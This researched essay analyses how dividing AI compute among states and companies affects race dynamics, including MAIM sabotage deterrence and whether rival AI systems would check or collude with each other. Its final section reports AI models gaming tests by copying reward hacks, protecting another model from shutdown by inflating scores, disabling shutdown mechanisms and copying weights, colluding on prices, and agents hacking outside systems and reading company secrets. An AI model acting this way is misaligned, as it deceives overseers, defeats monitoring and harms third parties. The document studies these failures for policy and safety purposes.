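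Another objection is that a limit on the pace of development tends to preserve the existing ranking of companies at home. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but observes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rule, but it does not show that slowing down would be a mistake.

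### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect militaries to break any voluntary pause because they want the most dangerous capabilities. They also reject a US government project to win the race outright, because rivals could see it from satellites and would not wait for it to finish. If the project succeeded, rivals would be at the mercy of the United States, and if it lost control of its AI, they could die along with everyone else.

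*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that states will sabotage any AI project that seems close to giving one country dominance. Knowing this, each state should hesitate to start one. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. According to the paper, MAIM already exists by default.

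The threats escalate in five steps, starting with espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model is disappointing and nobody is sure why. The third is open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and the fourth is physical attacks on the buildings. In the fifth, states threaten targets unrelated to AI.

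Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for keeping this standoff from becoming a war. Each side must make clear how it would respond to different actions, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. States should build large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos. They should let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from a service that answers customers' questions. They should also prevent chip smuggling, because deterrence depends on keeping large stocks of chips away from leaders who would ignore a threat.

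Another condition is that neither side tries to make its data centres invulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason. A state that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first.

Sabotage is a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation because a state whose project is sabotaged may lose little more than the project. In the earlier example, where a holder valued its share at 50 and dominance at 100, severe punishment for failure deterred any attempt with less than a 75% chance of success. If a holder that fails loses only its project and is left with 40, an attempt becomes worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds about 17%. Suppose the attempt would succeed 60% of the time without interference. Rivals would then have to stop more than 72% of such attempts to deter the holder from trying.

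Sabotage deters a rival mainly by making its AI project unlikely to succeed, so the sabotage has to be reliable. A state whose project is sabotaged can also try again, which it could not easily do after a nuclear war.

### Many enclaves, many targets

Spreading a project over many sites makes it easier to notice but harder to stop. Suppose a state secretly trains a model at ten sites, and its rivals have a 20% chance of discovering each one. They have an 89% chance of finding at least one, compared with 20% if there were only one site. But if they attack all ten and each attack has an 80% chance of success, they have only an 11% chance of disabling every site.

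The surviving sites matter because research speed falls more slowly than compute. If the attackers destroyed eight of the ten sites, the project would keep a fifth of its chips and, by the square-root estimate, about 45% of its research speed, although it might no longer be able to train its largest models. These figures assume that the attacks succeed or fail independently. A flaw in software that all ten sites use could disable them together, so a cyberattack may be much more effective than missiles against scattered sites.

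When more states have enclaves, more of them can block a dangerous project, but the risk that one will attack a harmless project by mistake also rises. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. If each rival independently has a 10% chance a year of wrongly reaching that conclusion, a state with one rival faces a 10% annual risk of a mistaken attack, and a state with four rivals faces a 34% risk.

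Rivals could stop a project in a foreign data centre without violence, because the landlord or the host government could disconnect the tenant within hours. If a Chinese company rented chips in Johor, for example, a missile strike on them would hit Malaysia and probably American-owned property, while disconnecting the company would avoid that damage. A partition in which the great powers depended on neutral hosts might therefore be calmer than one in which they kept all their chips at home, but neither power would place its most important project in a neutral country.

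### Would the threat hold?

States may not be able to see when a rival is getting close. Satellites can show a new data centre, but a software breakthrough might not change anything visible. Jason Ross Arnold made this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spying, and claim that one unknown flaw in office messaging software or a phone would be enough to watch most companies. They also suggest that AI inspectors could one day check a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules.

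Spies might well steal the documents, but understanding them is harder. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and still could not determine how much faster the company's progress had become. An intelligence agency with partial access could easily mistake a routine improvement for the start of a breakout, or miss a real breakout.

Even with perfect information, governments would have to agree on what justifies an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents fully autonomous AI research as the clearest candidate for an attack, and distinguishes it from research in which AI assists people. But developers are handing their research over to AI gradually, so there may be no particular day when a company crosses that line. The paper proposes spelling out the escalation ladder in advance and using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. A law setting the limits Amodei wants on the speed of AI self-improvement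 would also give foreign governments a clearer line to watch, provided they believed that the United States enforced it.

Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly, because the developers would still know how to build the model and could keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced the machines and continued to enrich uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a state could not escape repeated attacks by moving its data centres underground. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. They also do not expect the standoff to last for decades, because its purpose is to make each side prefer inspections to the constant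 risk of sabotage.

That reply is reasonable if a delay of some months leads to negotiations, but weaker if the target responds by hiding its next project better.

The most serious objection is that an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. They also want data centres built in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Developers have not consistently followed that advice. SpaceX's Colossus 1, for example, is in Memphis.

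Better computer security would also remove the less violent options. Companies need strong defences to keep criminals and rival states from stealing their weights, and *Superintelligence Strategy* urges better protection against theft by rogue actors. But if those defences also kept out a rival state's hackers, a government that wanted to stop a project would have only missiles left. It might then strike, or it might do nothing, in which case the deterrent would have failed. A joint off-switch, which the paper mentions, would avoid that choice, but it requires the kind of agreement that MAIM was supposed to work without at first.

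### When does dividing compute calm a race?

Equal shares are the most dangerous division if the holders are hostile and cannot verify each other's precautions. In the 2013 model, a developer with no advantage over its rivals cannot take any precautions without falling behind. Equal shares become much safer if both sides can agree to be careful and check that the other is doing so, because neither then has to win to feel secure.

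Dividing compute is also more likely to calm a race if the countries and companies that hold it expect catching up to take years and a temporary lead to be worth little. They can then respond to a rival's new data centre by building their own, as Waltz expected, without cutting back on safety or attacking. If they believe a lead of a few months could be decisive, the same division gives several parties a reason to take those risks and leaves the loser with enough power to retaliate.

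The current division of compute is probably making the race more dangerous. The leading American developers are close together, the United States and China distrust each other, and neither the companies nor the two countries have agreed to verified limits on how fast they develop AI. The race among the American companies should be easier to slow, since they are under one government and several of their leaders have asked it to help.

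## Can companies balance one another inside one country?

Companies can keep one another in check inside one country, but only while the government enforces the rules and does not want their compute for itself. Having a government above them makes their balance easier to maintain than one among states, but that government could also end it with a single law.

### A government above them

A rising state cannot credibly promise restraint because no court can hold it to the promise, but courts can hold companies to theirs. If a cloud company signs a ten-year contract to rent chips to a developer and breaks it after two, the developer can sue for damages. A company that is falling behind therefore has less reason to act before it is too late, as long as damages can make up for the loss and the court rules in time. Neither is certain if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

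Companies also cannot lawfully attack each other, whereas a state that fears a rival's AI project might sabotage the rival's data centre. A company can outspend its rival, hire away the rival's researchers, complain to a regulator or ask Congress for new rules. The threat of sabotage might deter a state from seeking dominance, but American developers do not face that threat from one another, so they depend on the government to stop a rival that goes too far.

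A corporate enclave can also disappear in a business deal. SpaceX took over xAI. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI developer, and licensed its models without formally buying the company. The US government can sue to block a merger that would substantially reduce competition, but deals like the one with Inflection are harder to challenge.

### Landlords who are also rivals

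OpenAI and Anthropic barely have enclaves in the strict sense, because they rent most of their chips from cloud companies. Some of those companies also compete with them or own part of them. Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025.

Suppose Amazon had shut Anthropic out of its Indiana campus at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic would have lost about 500,000 of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents and kept 690,000. If half of the original total had been serving customers, and Anthropic continued to serve them all, its research compute would have fallen from 595,000 H100-equivalents to 95,000. By the square-root estimate, research would have slowed to about 40% of its former speed. Anthropic could have kept more compute for research by turning customers away, but it would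 have lost revenue that helps pay for the compute.

Replacing the chips would have been slow and expensive. Prices for renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. All of SpaceX's Colossus 1 would have replaced only three-fifths of the loss. The 2026 deal with SpaceX may cost Anthropic more in a year than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

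Amazon would have suffered too, losing the rent and some of the value of its investment. It would have needed a new tenant for a campus full of its own Trainium2 chips, and other customers would have wondered whether they were next.

Google has more to gain from a cut-off because its own laboratory, DeepMind, could use the chips. If Google took back 300,000 H100-equivalents from Anthropic and gave them to DeepMind, DeepMind's research would speed up by about 9% and Anthropic's would slow down by about 14%. In an ordinary year, that advantage would be a poor reason to give up billions of dollars in rent, but it would be a much better one if Google believed that whoever automated AI research first would dominate the industry.

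A developer can protect itself against losing a supplier by renting from several companies. A developer with two equal suppliers loses about 29% of its research speed if one of them leaves, but a developer with five loses only 11%. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. But each additional supplier's data centres may hold a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them from.

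### Several projects or one?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought give the strongest reason for keeping several developers. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. AI systems that do the same work might not refuse. A head of state or a company could openly make them loyal to one person, or an insider could train them to be secretly loyal. A small group could also keep to itself the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design.

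Rival developers help most against that last danger. If three companies have models of similar strength, courts, legislators and the political opposition can get help from a model the plotters do not control. A rival's model could also help inspectors look for hidden loyalties.

But having more developers creates more opportunities for someone to plant a secret loyalty. Suppose each of three developers independently has a 10% chance of producing a subverted model. The chance that at least one does is 27%, while the chance that all three do is 0.1%. Having three developers instead of one therefore almost triples the risk of a coup if one subverted model is enough to carry it out, but cuts the risk by 99% if a single unsubverted model can stop it. A government that wants this protection must buy from several companies and not let any one of them supply most of its military's AI.

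The argument for a single project is that it would mean fewer competitors and better security. In the 2013 race model, if nobody knows anyone's capability and both constants are 1, five American companies and one Chinese rival face an 83% chance of disaster. If the five merge, two teams remain and the chance falls to 50%. However, safety in that model depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a threefold rise in enmity would cancel the benefit of going from six teams to two. China could well see a national American project as a bid for dominance.

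A single project would also have only one set of weights to protect. If each of five companies had an independent 20% chance a year of losing its weights to a foreign state, the chance that at least one did would be 67%. One project would attract more spies, but it would be safer unless its annual risk exceeded 67%. The government could also give it protection that private companies cannot buy.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson were unsure whether merging Western projects would reduce racing overall or improve security, and tentatively opposed it because it would concentrate so much power. Their conclusion seems right as long as the United States and China remain close rivals. The government could require several companies to meet military-grade security standards without merging them, but recreating independent developers after a merger would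 be much harder.

### What can the state take?

The US government has several ways to bring many enclaves under its control. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders ahead of others and direct scarce materials to national defence. The government can also take over companies' operations outright, as Woodrow Wilson did with the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before. The government ran them until 1920. When Harry Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War without such a law, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Congress could authorise a takeover of AI data centres, though the government would have to compensate the owners.

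A government can also put pressure on a company through what it buys, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

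On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

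Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic most of its chips, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have made them choose between Anthropic and the US military, so the government could have taken away most of Anthropic's compute without seizing any data centres.

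The Justice Department later told the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Even so, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about working with it. The company feared that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

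The California court suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no legal power to ban contractors from all dealings with it. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

However, on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other supply chain designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. This is the danger of secret loyalties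 from the government's side. The California court had found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it, but that finding does not rule out a hidden limit built in beforehand.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

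The dispute is fairly good evidence that American courts can protect a company's independence, but they may protect it least during a military conflict, when a government is most likely to want the company's compute. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that financial harm to one company mattered less than judges interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

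Competition among developers also weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Having several developers makes it harder for any one company to either dictate to the government or restrain it. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contract, and the company could not see how the military used Claude.

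Anthropic had some protection because the government depended on good models. By April, officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

Companies in an authoritarian state have much less protection of either kind. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among citizens, the state, companies and AI systems, but only for liberal democracies, because the proposal needs a political system that can distribute power. Competition between Alibaba and Huawei, however fierce, does little to restrain the Chinese government.

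### When may competitors cooperate?

Developers that check one another can also cooperate, in harmful or useful ways. They could agree to raise prices, or to spend no more on safety than the law requires. They could also warn each other about attacks, or jointly promise to test their models more carefully. Competition law exists to stop the harmful agreements, but it can also hinder useful ones.

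In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. For most others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

| What the developers agree to do | Who may lose | Likely treatment in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Fix prices or divide up customers | Customers | Illegal, and possibly a crime |
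| Do no more on safety than the law requires | The public | Hard to defend |
| Share reports of attacks and accidents | Almost nobody | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Use the same safety tests | Small rivals, if the tests are expensive | Courts weigh benefits and harm |
| Delay new models or limit training compute | Customers, at least at first | Risky without approval in law |

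An agreement between competitors can harm the public even if it doesn't fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The carmakers had the technology to clean the exhaust more thoroughly and had discussed it in technical meetings. AI developers that met to set safety standards could similarly agree on a low standard and promise not to exceed it.

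A joint slowdown has the opposite purpose but could look similar to a court. At the recent rate of cost decline, if it delayed cheaper models by six months, customers would pay about 3.6 times what they otherwise would for the same results. The companies would say that unrestrained competition is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in 1978, when an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices led to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress, not the engineers, should decide whether competition was harmful.

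Developers can still lawfully join together to ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, and obeying such a limit would not be a conspiracy. The Defense Production Act offers another route. It lets the government direct companies, but it also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives the participants a legal defence if they are sued under competition law. The government used this provision for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dario Amodei's pacing plan asks for government help because of the legal risk under competition law, and the Act might provide that help, although it also threatened Anthropic's independence.

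### The White House Accord

The leading developers' most prominent joint safety commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord recommends for companies that train and deploy leading models:

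- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work and receives the reports.

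The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and President Trump's approval probably does not protect the meetings from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal support from officials was no defence for oil companies that had propped up prices.

Three of the four layers are inside the company, where executives may be able to ignore them. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee could help if it heard such warnings directly and was willing to overrule the chief executive.

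Karpf doubts that outside evaluators would do much better. Twelve days before the accord, he wrote about a similar proposal from Amodei. He pointed out that supervisors inside banks have influence because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours at an AI company earn will probably end up applying for jobs there. If the company pays them well instead, they depend on it for their income. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Without a law, a company can also withdraw an evaluator's access when the findings become inconvenient.

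The accord could still make it easier to notice when a company falls short, because all six signatories have publicly accepted the same basic duties. But none of the four layers limits how much compute a company may use or how quickly it may develop new models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, did not sign. They could help enforce the accord by refusing to rent chips to developers that failed an audit. A joint refusal can break competition law, however, so Congress would probably have to authorise it.

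## Would AI systems in separate enclaves check each other or collude?

AI systems in rival enclaves could catch one another's misconduct, but probably less reliably than the same number of independent checkers would. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and in experiments some models have copied each other's cheating or protected each other from being shut down. Nobody knows whether much more capable systems would go further and bargain with each other against people.

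The hope is that separate AI systems would check each other. Suppose an American company, a Chinese company and a European government each train a leading model on their own chips, with their own staff. If the American model began to deceive its owners or break into other computers, the other two might notice, warn people, or defend the computers under attack. But the systems might collude instead, even if their owners remained bitter rivals.

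### Can people make a plot too hard to keep?

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than humans. A fraud is harder to sustain when it has to get past auditors, competitors and specialists who know different things and gain by exposing it. People could set up AI systems in the same way, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults. If one honest critic can expose a false answer, collusion can succeed only if every critic takes part.

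*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's later restatement of the argument, sets out conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI system. National enclaves meet only some of these conditions.

| What makes collusion harder | Would separate enclaves provide it? |
|---|---|
| Many systems have to take part | Probably not, since few countries or companies can train a leading model |
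| One defector can ruin the plot | Yes, if the defector can reach people with the power to act |
| The systems have different histories and goals | Partly, because owners differ but training overlaps |
| The systems can exchange little information | Only if their owners keep them off the internet |
| Each decision stands alone | No, because rivals deal with each other for years |
| The systems know little about their situation | Hardly, since so much about leading models is public |

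Drexler was describing question-answering systems whose designers control what each one sees. When compute is divided among countries and companies, nobody designs the whole arrangement, and each owner has reasons to connect its system to the outside world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks such arrangements would fail against very capable systems. He expects that 20 systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they could all do better by it. Each could predict how the others think, then cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People could not join the bargain on equal terms because they could not tell which systems would honor it.

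AI systems with different goals could still collude. Two systems that want to use the world's resources in different ways might both prefer getting half of them to being switched off. They would have nothing to bargain over only if their goals were exact opposites, so that any gain for one was an equal loss for the other. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the related possibility that a world with several AI powers might later unite by treaty, since advanced AI could make promises easier to check and enforce.

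But a system with unusual goals may have no more in common with another AI than with people, so it could also side with people if they offered it enough. A small model shows what this depends on. Suppose *n* systems could seize control and share it equally, but one report to humans would stop them. Each system values complete control at 1 and a failed plot at 0. It believes that each of the others will stay silent with probability *q*, independently, and people offer a reward worth *r* for reporting the plot. Joining pays when

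*q*ⁿ⁻¹ / *n* > *r*

If *q* is 95% and there are two systems, joining is worth 0.475. With 20 systems, there is only a 38% chance that all 19 others stay silent, so joining is worth about 0.019, and a reward of 0.03 makes reporting the better choice. But if the 20 systems could predict each other perfectly, *q* would be 1 and joining would be worth 0.05, which is more than the reward.

Drexler and Yudkowsky differ mainly over whether people can keep *q* low. Drexler thinks designers can do so by controlling what the systems know and what they can tell each other. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently capable systems will work out what the others would do despite these controls. They also disagree about whether powerful AI needs lasting goals. Drexler expects systems that do limited tasks to be useful enough, and a system with no goals beyond its current task has no use for a share of the world.

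A partition between the United States and China alone would be close to the two-system case, where collusion is easiest. People would also struggle to promise a system a credible reward for reporting a plot, since they could switch the system off afterward.

### Five inspectors with the same blind spot

Systems can fail as checks without colluding. Suppose five AI systems look for violations, and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same violation once in 100,000 cases:

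0.1⁵ = 0.00001

Suppose the systems share a flaw that makes them all miss the same 5% of violations. The chance that they all miss a given violation rises to about 5%, which is 5,000 times as high. Adding a hundred more systems with the same flaw would not reduce that chance.

Real AI systems are nowhere near independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine AI judges on about 1,000 items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. The correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide, averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts *k* judges with an average correlation of *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

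*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For this panel the answer is 2.2. However many judges of the same kind joined, the number could never exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. So using different models reduces correlated errors, but much less than one might hope.

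Having different developers may help even less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

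Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, but someone whom one model wrongly rejects might gain little by applying to an employer that uses another.

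An AI inspector may also be too generous to a system that resembles it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from Meta as 67% correct. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Meta's model scored 51% and the smaller model 41%.

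Developers use much of the same public text and similar training methods, so some overlap in their models' behavior is unsurprising. Distillation can also pass on a model's habits along with its abilities. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the optional steps that 18 models from eight developers took in customer service tasks, such as double-checking a reservation before cancelling it. Kimi K2, from China's Moonshot AI, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of these choices, slightly more than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1, at 81%. Other developers' models ranged from 68% to 80%.

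This similarity does not prove that Moonshot used Claude's outputs. But in a controlled experiment, Yang and colleagues found that distillation made a model's habits more like its teacher's and less like those of an unrelated model. Models in a Chinese enclave could therefore have habits that came from models in an American one, even if the two sides never exchanged chips.

Some claims about similarity between models are exaggerated. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that models give nearly identical answers to creative tasks. They found that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, and that changing the prompts made answers more varied. This is a good reason to distrust broad claims that all models think alike, but it does not explain why models choose the same wrong answers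 to factual questions.

### High prices without a conversation

Economists have tested AI systems for collusion by having them run competing businesses. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

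In many such experiments, all the sellers use the same model, which makes coordination easier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed small models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated each combination 20 times. The sellers could see one another's past prices but could not communicate.

The competitive price would have been 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price, any one of them could increase its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, at least for a round, by cutting its price to 1.50.

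In markets where Claude ran every seller, the sellers earned 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would make. Sellers run by Google's Gemini earned 72%, and those run by DeepSeek earned 24%. OpenAI's sellers earned none of it because their prices usually drifted so high that they lost customers, not because they competed on price.

| Models in the mixed market | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average when each model runs a whole market |
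|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| All four developers | 2% | 40% |

Mixing developers did not reliably reduce collusion. Together, Gemini and DeepSeek, an American and a Chinese model, kept prices well above the competitive level. The market with all four developers looks more promising, but none of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. OpenAI's model was so erratic that two sellers run by it were enough to keep most markets from settling, so unpredictability may have disrupted coordination more than honesty did.

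The sellers in this experiment coordinated just by watching each other's prices, without secret messages. Cutting the direct links between rival AI systems in separate enclaves would make explicit bargains harder, but the systems might still coordinate by observing what the others do in public.

### Copying a cheat and protecting a colleague

AI systems can also learn misconduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents wrote programs, and each program had one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

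Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, the agents could see their teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too.

When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat that the check had not marked as accepted, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after acceptance, 82% cheated. A system in one enclave might similarly have little influence if it gave its warning after another enclave's owners had approved the behaviour.

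The 94% comes from a single OpenAI model. When another OpenAI model saw one accepted cheat, its cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and a third OpenAI model's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This gives some hope that a rival's system will behave differently. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

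Separation also seemed to limit the spread of cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, earlier exposure to a cheat made little difference (39% compared with 32%). Rival enclaves would rarely share a work log, so cheating should spread less between them in this way, although their programmers reuse much of the same public code.

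A check fails more directly if the inspector protects the system it is inspecting. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on an experiment in which researchers at two University of California campuses asked seven leading models to assess another model or manage its files at a fictional company. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven sometimes tried to prevent the shutdown, although nobody had told them to.

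Some models inflated the other model's scores, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly and refused to do the task. This protective behaviour was weaker when the two models had a bad history, but it did not disappear.

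The researchers do not know why this happened. The models may have been acting out a familiar kind of story, or applying too broadly a rule against causing harm. Neither explanation requires AI systems to be loyal to each other or to plan against humans. Whatever the reason, a government that used one AI system to inspect another would get a false report.

### Do borders separate systems on a network?

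According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had coordinated for months on an internal message board, where they shared hacking techniques. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. Inside OpenAI, they also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a tool the company used for security monitoring.

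The agents also reached systems in other countries. They took over a German programming wiki and posted more than 18,000 messages there, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026). Parrack notes that in Australia they got into a restricted portal for Medicare data and an app for parks in New South Wales. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

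These agents crossed legal borders without moving any chips. Germany could disconnect the wiki's server but not switch off the agents, because they were running on OpenAI's machines. The border still determined who could stop them. At the end of July, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) stated that no agents had left OpenAI's network, so shutting down OpenAI's computers would have stopped them. If the agents had copied their weights to servers abroad, several governments might have had to act together to stop them.

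If a foreign company's AI agents can run programs on an enclave's servers, the enclave is no longer closed to its rivals, regardless of its location or owner. A national border that keeps foreign police away from the servers may not stop a foreign AI system from using them.

These incidents are weaker evidence that rival systems would collude, because the agents all came from one company, and copies of the same or closely related models coordinate more easily than systems with different training. But the incidents do show that AI systems can organise themselves without being asked, which a partition would have to prevent between enclaves as well as within them.

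### What would real separation cost?

An owner can make collusion harder by limiting its system's connections. It could keep training and testing machines off the internet, and have people carry evidence to the AI inspector and bring back its answer. But an isolated system cannot do most online work. It would also be poor at defending against a live cyberattack, because it would receive evidence of the attack only when somebody brought it.

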